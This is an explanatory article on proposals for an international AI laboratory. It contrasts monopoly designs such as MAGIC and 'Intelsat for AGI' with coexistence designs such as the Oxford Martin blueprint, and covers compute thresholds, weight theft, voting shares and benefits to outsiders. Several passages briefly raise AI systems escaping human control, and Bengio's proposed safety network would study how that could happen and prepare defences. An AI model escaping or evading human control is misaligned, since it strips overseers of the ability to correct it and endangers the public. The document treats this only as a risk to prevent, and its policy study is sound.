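# Monopoly and coexistence designs for an international AI laboratory

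## What a joint AI laboratory is, and where the two designs part

A joint AI laboratory builds or studies advanced artificial intelligence with funding and oversight from several governments. It does this work itself, unlike an inspectorate such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff check what states do with nuclear material. Researchers, former company employees and some advisers to the European Union have proposed such laboratories since 2017, mostly by analogy with CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European governments set up in Geneva in 1954. Some of them want to pool money and machines on a scale that no single country can afford, others want to keep dangerous research in one well-guarded place, and others want to give universities and smaller states an alternative to the big technology companies.

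The proposals differ most on a point that many of them never raise: once a joint laboratory exists, may anyone else do frontier work?

Under a monopoly design, the member states agree that only the joint laboratory may do frontier development, and their other frontier programmes must stop, whether a ministry, an army or a private company runs them. The idea has a nuclear precedent in the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous atomic work under one international authority. Its most direct AI version is MAGIC, a proposed consortium with the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Under a coexistence design, national and company laboratories may continue alongside the joint laboratory, either freely or under limits.

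A monopoly can also begin with only some states. In a coalition monopoly, a group of countries close their own programmes in favour of a joint laboratory, then induce or press outsiders to respect the arrangement. One way to do this is to control access to chips. A scheme published by the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risk, pairs a joint laboratory with a monitoring agency. Only countries that sign a verifiable commitment to safe computing practices could import enough chips to accumulate large amounts of computing power. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would start with a pilot project, receive more investment if the pilot goes well, absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries.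 The partnership would thus begin as a coexistence project and become a coalition monopoly before trying to extend the arrangement further. To a government outside the coalition, the coalition monopoly would look much like coexistence with one very large rival.

### Compute and weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. The term is hard to use in a treaty because the frontier moves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 but has long since fallen behind. Inspectors also cannot measure what a system can do before its developers have trained it. Drafters therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model, because they can count it in advance. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which an agreement's rules apply.

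Training compute has grown quickly. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at about 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, ten thousand times more. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate because OpenAI never published one. Belfield considers another ten-thousandfold increase, to 2×10^29 FLOP, possible by 2030. The data centre for such a run would need about 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips of the H100 class (an Nvidia processor that analysts use as a standard unit), at a cumulative cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. No university, open-source group or start-up can raise that much. A rule that applied only to runs of that size would therefore bind very few organisations, which is a large part of why compute thresholds appeal to people who design agreements.

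Compute is only a proxy for capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so a model below a compute threshold next year may outperform one above it today. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, proposes a joint project of countries and companies. He worries that if everyone in it knew all its algorithmic discoveries, leaks would make it easier for outside projects to keep up. He suggests testing whether the project could divide that knowledge among its staff, but concedes that too much division might make outsiders trust it less.

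Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. A thief who copies the weights doesn't need the chips or electricity for a training run and never crosses the training threshold. A laboratory with an exclusive right to train therefore has an exclusive capability only while it keeps the weights secure. For this reason, Brundage's plan starts with security and calls for the partners to reach the top level of a five-level scale of weight protection from RAND, an American research organisation, before they pool their work on capabilities.

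The distinction between training a model and running one also affects what a prohibition covers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI. It would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications, so states could forbid building stronger systems without switching off existing ones.

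### Where the line stands

Every ban on frontier development needs a threshold to specify which training runs it forbids. Suppose that the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP, the figure Belfield gives for the time of writing, and that states agree only that nobody outside the joint laboratory may train a model with more than a stated amount of compute.

Two treaties creating a joint AI laboratory could be identical except for the limit they set on training compute outside it. A limit of 10^25 operations would be a total ban on frontier development outside the laboratory, because it is below the level that national programmes have already reached. Even a model the size of GPT-4 would exceed it, so the leading programmes would have to give up work they are already doing. A limit of 10^27 would be a cap, under which the same programmes could continue and even grow tenfold before reaching it.

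"Total" refers only to the frontier. Companies and universities would still train smaller models below the threshold for medicine, translation or any other purpose. A cap does not settle whether the joint laboratory must stay under it too. The laboratory might observe the cap like everyone else, or it might be the only one to train models above it. In the second case, it would coexist with national programmes up to the cap and hold a monopoly beyond it.

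A compute ceiling drafted as a modest cap can also become a total ban if states take years to agree on it while laboratories keep scaling up. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have let the developers of GPT-2 use five hundred times more compute, but four years later it would have been a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. Belfield's definition of frontier runs as those "larger than any yet carried out" avoids this problem because the threshold rises with the record. A ban on such runs, with the record fixed at signature, would be a cap with no headroom in the terms above, since it would hold the leading developers at their current scale without requiring anyone to scale down.

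### One label for both designs

Most people know the joint laboratory as "CERN for AI". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, publicly suggested the idea at a United Nations summit in Geneva in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in the city. The Simon Institute, a Geneva policy organisation, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the name. They include a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing power, and a joint project to build frontier models. Only the last gives an obvious reason to ask whether other laboratories should close, and many people who want such a project would leave them open.

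Several versions need the other laboratories to stay in business. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, considered a CERN-like body for safety research and found that it would need privileged access to the models and training data of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Without those companies' laboratories, it would have little to study. It would probably not control the most capable systems itself, and unless the law required the companies to share information, it would depend on their goodwill. By 2023 Marcus also favoured a "CERN for AI safety", which is narrower than a laboratory that builds the strongest systems.

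European versions mostly aim to build capacity. CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, has campaigned since 2018 for publicly owned infrastructure and for research done before companies compete over products. The European Commission's scientific advisers used the label for a distributed institute that would give academics computing power and data, as Science|Business, a Brussels news service, reported. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, more ambitiously wants a laboratory whose core mission is trustworthy AI, with 35 billion euros over three years to make its computing power competitive with that of the leaders. Such a laboratory would still be one more developer at the frontier, and European governments have no power to close an American or Chinese one. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* makes a similar case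 for a partnership of "bridge powers", states that could pool their strengths rather than grow more dependent on others. It cites as precedents CERN and Airbus, which has always competed with Boeing.

At least one project is already called a joint AI laboratory, although it has no central laboratory. ICAIN, a network that Switzerland launched, pools computing power, data and researchers for work on climate, agriculture, health and humanitarian aid, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

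The phrase "CERN for AI" is also used for the monopoly design. In the Future of Life Institute's 2024 publication, it means a scientific megaproject that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility and distribute the resulting models under the monitoring agency's supervision. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has made remarks that could fit this version. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if all the other companies were willing. He answered "I think so" and added that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as human-level AI drew near. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the exchange, puts it under "A CERN for AI". His answer was conditional on the other companies' agreement, and it leaves open whether he had one exclusive project in mind.

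CERN itself gives little support to the monopoly reading. While it ran its accelerators, Fermilab in the United States and DESY in Germany ran large ones of their own, and no treaty forbade it. Proposals can instead borrow CERN's way of governing. Each member state has one vote on its council and sends two delegates, one for the government and one for the country's scientists. Critics of loose uses of the CERN label look at features of this kind. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, argues that none of the Commission's initiatives deserves the label. It draws on a list of reasons for CERN's success that includes a founding treaty, purely public funding, and independence from industry and from any single nation. Either a monopoly laboratory or a coexisting one could have all of these features.

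GCSP called the idea ambiguous when it announced a debate on it, and listed the open choices: whether to train frontier models, build socially useful applications or do basic safety research; whether to have one site, a network or a shared fund; and whom to include. The list omits what would happen to everybody else's laboratories. Brundage raises that question in the seventh of nine things that his own definition of a "CERN for AI" leaves unspecified: how far the project "consolidates AI development and deployment" and how far it complements existing efforts that continue alongside it.

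Brundage's wording makes consolidation a matter of degree. In his scenario, a small coalition of companies and countries grows over time and becomes the leading developer, well ahead of all others. He still expects projects outside the collaboration and plans for keeping an advantage over them. A project can gain that kind of lead by attracting the best engineers and the most chips, with no law against competitors. Consolidation in his sense is therefore broader than a monopoly design, which requires a rule that other programmes must stop.

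### What to ask of either design

A government that receives one of these proposals will first want to know what it must give up. This could include its own programme, its companies' freedom to train large models, money, chips, or secrets about how its best systems work. The companies will want to know the same, and the answer may be different for them.

Each party will also want to verify that the others are keeping the agreement. What it must look for depends on the threshold. Under a total ban, it must detect any training run above a low threshold, while under a cap it must check that known runs stay below a high one. Under a coexistence design with no limit on national programmes, there may be little to verify beyond members' contributions and how the laboratory uses them.

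Many advocates support a joint laboratory because they expect it to reduce racing, which means cutting back on safety or caution to reach a capability before a rival. A given design could reduce racing, leave it unchanged, or add another competitor, depending on who stays outside the laboratory, how far behind they are, and what they believe it is doing.

Finally, members may leave, openly or in secret. Breakout means leaving or violating an agreement in order to build the forbidden capability before others can respond. Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to do this until it has the capability, and the other members have only that long to notice and act. It would be much shorter for a state that has kept its chips and engineers, or that holds a copy of the joint laboratory's weights, than for one that has to rebuild.

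## How an agreement gives one laboratory exclusive rights

A treaty gives a joint laboratory exclusive rights through two provisions, both of which are necessary. Each party agrees to stop frontier development on its territory, and the laboratory is allowed to continue. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter to governments, calls for worldwide limits on training compute and for a "CERN for AI Safety" where states would pool resources and expertise. Nothing in its list of components would let that laboratory exceed the limits, so it would be bound by them like everyone else.

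*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one highly secure facility the exclusive right to develop advanced AI and placing a global moratorium on everyone else. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition that usually means AI able to match people across a wide range of intellectual work. The paper leaves aside whether states would accept the moratorium and what legislation it would need, so it mostly describes an end state.

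Proponents of exclusivity argue that if a system can gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, an audit of the finished system comes too late, so overseers need the power to watch training and abort it. They conclude that all such work must happen in one centralised facility. But overseers with that power could also work in several laboratories, so the case for a single site needs other arguments, mainly about time and secrecy.

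*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, sketches a coalition monopoly called "Intelsat for AGI", after the intergovernmental satellite operator. Forethought uses a demanding definition of AGI, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. It offers the note as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The note includes a plain-English treaty text, whose clauses do not always match the summary that precedes it.

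### Whom the agreement binds

A treaty binds states, which must then regulate their companies. Under MAGIC, signatories would order cloud-computing providers to refuse any training run above a set size. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, since providers already track the size of runs for business reasons. That may be true for developers that rent their computers, but a developer that owns its data centres has no provider to refuse it, so its government would have to regulate it directly.

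The moratorium is meant to be global, but a treaty cannot bind a state that has not signed it. MAGIC's members would therefore withhold AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment from non-signatories and from signatories that break the rules. Until every capable state joined, MAGIC would in practice be a coalition monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues imagine that it would begin with the United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, imposing moratoriums at home and then building a treaty on them.

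*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a companion policy paper, proposed a timetable for such an agreement. One major country would adopt a national compute cap, a second summit would consider a treaty six months after the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and most of the major AI powers would sign within twelve months. There was no treaty by the end of those twelve months.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would enter into force sixty days after the second ratification. The global cap could therefore begin with only two parties, neither of which need be a leading AI power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, credits the draft jointly to Miotti and Akash Wasil.

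Intelsat for AGI would have nine founding members. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the semiconductor supply chain depends on them. Taiwan is also important to that supply chain, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part. Any country, including China, and any company worth more than a trillion dollars could become an ordinary member. Forethought concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative of the world's population, and unjust to most of it, but thinks nothing broader may be feasible.

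### The reserved zone and its edges

MAGIC would have the sole right to do advanced AI research "beyond a defined capability level", which Hausenloy and colleagues measure by training compute. They suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. By an outside estimate, GPT-4 had already been trained with about twenty times that amount when they published, so the threshold would have barred other laboratories from training models of that size from the start. Hausenloy and colleagues also suggest a lower threshold, above which national authorities would monitor and audit training runs but not forbid them.

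*Taking control* sets out the same tiers in more detail. Only MAGIC may train above a "moratorium threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Between that and a lower "danger threshold", companies may train if they give a regulator certified by MAGIC positive evidence that the risks are acceptably low. MAGIC does not restrict developers below the danger threshold. Miotti would also have MAGIC set and update the moratorium threshold. He has good reason to want it revised, since better algorithms make a given amount of compute more dangerous every year. But each reduction would expand MAGIC's own exclusive rights, and the only outside check he mentions is a meeting, at least once a year, where signatories discuss possible changes.

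The draft treaty reserves no AI development for a joint laboratory. Article II requires each party to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, civilian or military, of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP. A separate paragraph forbids human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of compute. Neither provision exempts a joint laboratory. Article VI commits the parties only to negotiate in good faith over an international agency. The agency would mainly verify compliance, but it would also study how to control very powerful systems and adjust the treaty's thresholds. The moratorium could end once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Until then, the party hosting the agency would have to prevent it from training systems above the threshold. Miotti presents the draft as a step towards an international AI organisation, but a later agreement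 would still have to grant the exclusive right that defines MAGIC.

Tolga Bilge's *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation* (2023) creates an exclusive right but limits it. According to Scholefield and colleagues' summary, a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would do safety research and develop models above 10^23 FLOP, but nobody, including the laboratory, could develop models above 2.5×10^25 FLOP. The upper limit is 250 times the lower one, and GPT-4 falls just below it. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose a framework convention, covered in the same review, that sets both limits by risk. The joint laboratory would handle development above a "tolerable" level of risk, and nobody could develop anything above an "unacceptable" level until adequate controls exist. The drafters care about risk, but it is much harder than compute to assess before a training run begins.

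Intelsat for AGI gives three versions of its exclusivity clause. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the more detailed account, they agree to stop training frontier models for AI research and development. In the treaty text, members may train above 10^27 FLOP if they get the organisation's approval and accept oversight to verify that the model cannot meaningfully automate AI research. This last version is a licensing rule that targets the ability Forethought fears most, AI that speeds up the making of better AI, and it could allow a very large model built for another purpose. It would also give the organisation discretion over its competitors' largest projects. The threshold was ten times the size of the largest training run by a 2025 estimate, and the organisation could change it later.

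| Design | Others need safeguards or oversight | Others may not train | The joint laboratory may not train |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Above a lower threshold | Above 10^24 FLOP | No fixed ceiling; it must first show that larger models would be safe |
| Draft treaty by Miotti | Above 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, unless the moratorium is lifted |
| Bilge's treaty | No separate tier | Above 10^23 FLOP | Above 2.5×10^25 FLOP |
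| Intelsat for AGI | No separate tier | Above 10^27 FLOP without approval | No fixed ceiling |

### What everyone else may still do

Hausenloy and colleagues promise that narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task such as medical imaging or fraud detection, would be unaffected. But their moratorium is based on the amount of compute used, whatever the purpose, and narrow systems would escape it because they need little. A developer who wanted to use 10^25 FLOP on a model of proteins would face the same prohibition as one building a general chatbot, unless MAGIC made an exception.

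The drafts differ over models that already exist. MAGIC's moratorium covers training runs, and its proponents do not explain what happens to large models that companies have already released. The draft treaty also covers possession and use, so, read literally, it would have required its parties to withdraw GPT-4 from the public. Anyone who developed or used a system above the treaty's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP would also have to show that they followed appropriate safeguards. Even GPT-2 is above that threshold, at about twice the figure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later draft would halt new capabilities but let people keep using current applications.

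Under Intelsat for AGI, members accept limits only on training runs of 10^27 FLOP or more. The open letter recommends giving people access to safe models through APIs to reduce the incentive to race. APIs let customers use a model over a network without holding its weights.

### Existing laboratories and their staff

MAGIC would replace the frontier companies, at least for frontier work. It would recruit leading researchers worldwide by offering them computing resources that no one else could lawfully use. In return, they would give up a good deal of personal freedom. Hausenloy and colleagues describe strict background checks, lifestyle monitoring, compartmentalized work, and non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison. Non-compete clauses would bar researchers from similar AI projects after they left. The site should be neutral and secure, for instance in Singapore, which has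 good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

They concede that broad international recruitment conflicts with secrecy. They would admit many countries to the moratorium but few people to the most sensitive research, and select those few by expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and, as far as possible, nationality. They also concede that work people can do remotely does not need a single site, and that a single site could slow safety research by suppressing rival approaches. Their fallback is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would still be a monopoly, since the network as a whole would hold the exclusive right, but it would be less secure than a single site.

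The MAGIC proposal does not discuss compensation for the companies. A firm that had spent billions on frontier models could keep its smaller systems but would presumably lose many of its best people to MAGIC.

Intelsat for AGI would instead contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs considerably larger than they would otherwise undertake. It would own the resulting models and other intellectual property, though its members could vote to transfer those rights to a private firm. A company that lost the contract could work below the threshold, ask for approval to go above it, or buy equity in the organisation and share its profits. Forethought hopes that this will make the plan more palatable to the private sector. If a single company won, though, the governments would depend on its engineers and would find it hard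 to replace the company halfway through without losing the project's lead.

### Who decides inside the laboratory

The MAGIC proposals give few details about how countries would make decisions together. Hausenloy and colleagues want membership open to all countries and benefits shared equitably among them, but propose no council, voting rule or veto. In *Taking control*, MAGIC may move to more powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" have compelling evidence that they can do so safely. Miotti does not explain how many leaders must agree, or what happens if the American president finds the evidence compelling and the Chinese president does not.

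Forethought's proposal is much more specific and ties votes to equity. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally by country and half by population. Non-founding members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies would get no vote. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block one alone.

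Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and, according to the summary, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. These decisions include the choice of contractor, the constraints on a model's values, the timing of deployment, any release of weights, and changes to the treaty. Any four of the other founders could therefore block a proposal the United States supports.

But the two-thirds vote threshold alone restrains the United States less than it appears to. If the total includes only votes that countries can cast, and only the founders have votes at first, the United States has 52 votes out of 67, or 78%, and meets the threshold by itself. Even if good-standing countries could vote their 10% and companies bought all of the remaining 23%, it would have 52 out of 77, or 68%, which is still enough. If the total includes every share, voting or not, the United States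 would need nearly all of the other founders' 15% or support from elsewhere. Forethought does not settle which total applies. If only votes that can be cast count, the headcount of founders is the only real check on American control, and the draft treaty in the note's appendix omits it.

### What outsiders receive

States that join MAGIC would share in its benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect its first results to be scientific, like AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and MAGIC could pass these on to members at almost no cost. Later, if general systems proved safe, members would divide the economic gains. Even a state whose citizens never entered the facility would therefore have reason to sign. A state that refused would face export controls on advanced chips and, in *Taking control*, sanctions and other diplomatic pressure.

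Intelsat for AGI would give benefits to a non-member "in good standing", meaning one that has verifiably not trained models above 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not launched cyber attacks or other aggression against members. Such a country would get a share of the profits, cheap access to some models through an API, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of any resources that AI makes newly valuable. Only members would be assured of being able to buy frontier chips. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

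Forethought intends these payments to give states a reason not to steal weights, spy or race. A country with no frontier programme would only be giving up something it was not going to do. China would give up a great deal, and its standing would depend on a body in which the United States has more than half the votes. The members would vote, as a major decision, on whether a country was in good standing and on how to enforce their promises to it.

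### Exclusive by law or by size

A laboratory can also end up alone at the frontier because nobody else can afford to be there. Forethought wants its proposed project to have a monopoly, in law or in fact, at least for a short time. The project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to be decisively ahead of any country that did not sign the agreement.

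Hausenloy and colleagues cite precedents of this second kind. CERN keeps control of the Large Hadron Collider because the machine is in its tunnel, and no single nation could replicate ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, given its cost and complexity. Neither project needed a moratorium. Hausenloy and colleagues still want one for AI, with good reason, because a trained model, unlike a particle collider, can be copied onto a disk, and the price of reaching a given AI capability falls as chips and algorithms improve.

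A lead based on size is also expensive to maintain. On current trends, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, so a run ten times larger would cost ten trillion. It concludes that governments would have to start fairly soon. It accepts that the spending would bring AGI forward, because it values control over the last stages more than a later arrival date. *A CERN for AI is a distraction, push for an IAEA instead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that without a pause elsewhere, a new laboratory would stay two or three model generations behind. Forethought's design would avoid much of that problem by contracting companies that already lead.

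A legal monopoly lasts only as long as states enforce it and keep updating the threshold to stay ahead of algorithmic progress. A monopoly based on size ends as soon as a rival raises enough money or finds a cheaper method, which the rival can do without breaking any agreement. Intelsat for AGI combines the two, binding its members by law and relying on size to stay ahead of everyone else.

### The case for a single laboratory, and the objections

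The strongest argument for exclusivity is that it gives the laboratory time. Forethought thinks that even the ability to stop for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable while AI systems are rapidly improving their successors. Developers with close rivals cannot easily do this. A laboratory with a secure lead could also speed up useful applications and hold back dangerous ones. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that exclusivity lets a laboratory accept the "safety tax", the loss of performance that comes with designs people can understand and limit, whereas in a competitive market the unsafe design wins. In their view, a moratorium would let MAGIC first reproduce existing capabilities in provably safe form, then expand slowly, and halt if it could not prove further systems safe. How much a monopoly would reduce racing depends on who remains outside it.

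Secrecy is the other main argument. Spies could steal frontier weights from any laboratory that holds them, so fewer laboratories mean fewer sets of weights to guard. This is convincing when the alternative is several competing companies. It is weaker, as Forethought acknowledges, when the alternative is one American government project, because an international project would involve more governments, which could make information security harder.

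The most serious objection is that the project would concentrate power. Whoever alone controls the most capable AI could use it against rivals, foreign governments or their own citizens, and nobody would have a comparable system with which to resist. Forethought lists the abuse of centralised power among its main hesitations, particularly compared with well-regulated private development, and treats an AI-enabled dictatorship as one of the worst outcomes. It replies that countries in a coalition would each fear being disempowered and would insist on checks. It also argues that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the median leader in a democratic coalition is safer than a single leader drawn at random. The project would also forbid models loyal to one country or person, split up the weights, and give founders kill switches to guard against an American seizure.

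This reply is persuasive if the United States would otherwise build AGI by itself, because some foreign constraint is better than none. It is a much weaker answer to the comparison with regulated companies, where power starts out divided. The argument about the median leader also conflicts with the voting rules, because a government with 52% of the votes is itself the median voter. The protection must therefore come from the rules for major decisions, which are weakest in the treaty text.

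Miotti argues that a few companies are already making, without democratic oversight, decisions that could affect everyone on earth, and that MAGIC would move those decisions to governments. His complaint about the present is fair, but it would carry more weight if MAGIC's proponents had specified how the governments would decide.

A single laboratory also leaves no independent group working at the same scale on a different approach to safety if its researchers choose the wrong one. The network of fewer than ten laboratories would only partly solve this. A more basic objection to the exemption is that if nobody knows how to build a system safely above 10^24 FLOP, moving the work from a company to an international facility would not make it safe, and a system that escaped human control there would be no less dangerous. Under the MAGIC proposal, the facility would not scale up until it had shown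 that its current models were safe, but MAGIC would produce and judge much of that evidence itself, under pressure from members waiting for benefits. Bilge's fixed upper limit answers the objection better because it binds the laboratory too. The draft treaty also bars everyone at first, but its agency would both gather the evidence for lifting the moratorium and adjust the threshold.

Leaks could be dangerous even if no model weights were stolen. If MAGIC learned to get the same capability from a smaller, more manageable model, a company or state could apply the technique to the largest available model and get a much stronger one. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from signatory countries, so MAGIC might have to withhold some of its best safety work from the people who could check it.

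The most ordinary objection to both designs is bureaucracy, but it affects them differently. If MAGIC's moratorium held everywhere, a slow committee would delay benefits but would not let a competitor get ahead. Intelsat for AGI has outside competitors, so it could lose the lead that makes pausing possible if it moved slowly. Forethought also worries that incompetent management could lead to humans losing control of AI. To reduce these risks, it proposes a small founding group, private contractors and simple majorities for most decisions. Simple majorities are quick because one government can form a majority alone, and each further check on that government would slow the organisation.

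## How a joint laboratory works beside national and company laboratories

A joint laboratory that lets other laboratories keep working independently needs no moratorium, no export controls against outsiders and no power to license its competitors. Its founders still have to settle who pays, who runs it and who owns the results, and their answers depend on what they want it to do. They may want it to build models that can compete with the leading companies' products, or to study and test the companies' models. They may also want it to give smaller states computing power and expertise they could not afford alone.

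### Building a competitive model

The Oxford Martin School made the fullest case for a competitive laboratory in its blueprint of November 2025. The blueprint's 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern neural networks. The blueprint is for bridge powers, states with strong researchers and some computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. Such a state can buy American or Chinese AI, but the supplier might copy sensitive data, worsen the terms or cut off the service. If it avoids foreign AI for that reason, its economy and armed forces may fall behind those of states that use it.

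The argument for pooling is that a training run costs the same however many people use the model afterwards, so countries that train one model together can split the bill. Running costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own. An Oxford Martin School blueprint projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. These figures extend past growth rates, and the blueprint says to treat them with caution. They may well be too low, since Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had expected runs of $5 to 10 billion as early as 2026.

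Members would contribute money, computing time, data or researchers in amounts the founders would negotiate, and would share the cost of expert labelling, in which specialists write or grade examples for a model to learn from. In return, members would get guaranteed, cheap access to the joint models, a share of the intellectual property and a stronger position in negotiations over AI rules. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally for members or release them openly.

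The blueprint would not require members to close any laboratory. Companies in member states could go on training their own models, though the blueprint expects them to leave the expensive general model to the partnership and concentrate on adapting it for particular uses. Sharing computers is harder, because a chip that is training the joint model cannot train a national one at the same time. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States, according to the database of known clusters that Oxford Martin School used.

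If each of the 79,000 chips did 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed, together they would do about 10^27 FLOP in a year. That is roughly twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The six countries could therefore have matched that run in about six months, but only by taking all of those chips away from the universities and firms using them. The database omits clusters that outsiders don't know about, so the countries would really have given up a smaller share of their chips. A coexistence agreement can still reduce the computing power available to national programmes, even if it doesn't forbid them anything.

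The blueprint recommends a few core sites rather than one in each member state, because a laboratory needs a critical mass of talented people in one place. Data centres elsewhere could join a training run over the network, with some loss of performance. Appointed managers would run the project under member states' oversight. This should avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed earlier multinational ventures. The blueprint has no voting rule, so it is hard to tell how much oversight the managers would face. The Centre for Future Generations has a similar plan for Europe, with one site for researchers and one to five for computers. The proposed laboratory would screen private investors and admit like-minded countries outside the EU.

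Both plans depend on attracting researchers. Oxford Martin School counts 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers as potential recruits because they come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China. A Canadian who has spent twenty years in California would be among the 87, so the figure shows how many people the partnership could approach but is weak evidence of how many would come. Europe has had trouble keeping even the people it trains. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations reported that 71% of AI researchers who attended graduate school in Europe stayed to work there, while more than 13% left for the United States.

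Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) summarizes a brief in which Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose a public-private frontier laboratory for countries in Europe and elsewhere, including Canada, Japan, Australia, Singapore and South Korea. It would develop AI as a public good on open infrastructure. CERN's members pay for research that they all may use, and nobody expects the laboratory to make a profit. Airbus, by contrast, had to compete with Boeing for sales. An "Airbus for AI" would likewise need customers who choose its models over American ones, or governments willing to subsidize it for a long time.

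### Studying and testing other laboratories' models

A laboratory can also work on safety without trying to build the strongest model. Bengio has argued since 2023 for a network of non-profit, publicly funded laboratories, overseen by several countries, that would study how advanced AI could escape human control and prepare defences. The case for a network is that if one laboratory lost control of a system, or a government seized it, the others could respond. MAGIC's proponents accept several laboratories only as a fallback, since each additional site is another target for spies. Bengio worries more about relying on one institution, and his network would not need an exclusive right to train advanced models.

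Members of such a network would contribute researchers, money and enough computing power to run and experiment on large models. They would get early warning of dangerous abilities, tests that every member could trust, and safety methods for their own developers. Small states would gain the most because few have a testing institute, and a government that cannot examine a model itself has to rely on the developer's account or another country's.

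Examining the companies' models is the one job that requires their cooperation. They would have to grant the privileged access that Chatham House described, and the depth of that access determines what the laboratory can learn. If its staff can only send questions to a finished model over a network, they can look for dangerous answers but can't examine the model's internal workings. With the weights, they can study those workings and retrain the model to bring out abilities that its developer has suppressed. With access during training, they can warn of dangers before the developer finishes the model. Each level of access exposes more of the company's secrets, and few companies would offer access during training unless a law or a large customer required it.

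A laboratory that builds competitive models is badly placed to test other people's, because a company submitting its weights would be giving them to a rival. A joint institution that did both jobs would need separate staff and computers, and safeguards strong enough to convince companies that the builders never saw what the testers received. Bengio has put his name to a plan for each kind of institution, so one person can reasonably want both, but it would be simpler to give the two jobs to different institutions.

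### Capacity for states with little of their own

European officials often invoke CERN for a more modest purpose. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* that she wanted to repeat CERN's success with AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training very large models. The EU would provide the infrastructure, and researchers, entrepreneurs and investors would bring the projects. The EU plans three large gigafactories and four medium ones, according to PAP's *Poland signs AI gigafactory agreement under EU program, official says*, and opened the call for them in July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

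A gigafactory lends computers to other people's projects and has no research programme of its own, so by itself it is not a joint laboratory. RAISE is not one either. It is a Commission scheme through which companies and foundations pledge models, computing time, software, data and training to scientists. The first donors include Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). The scheme gives a university in a small country some of what a joint laboratory would, without a founding treaty. But the university then depends on the goodwill of the donors, several of which sell AI.

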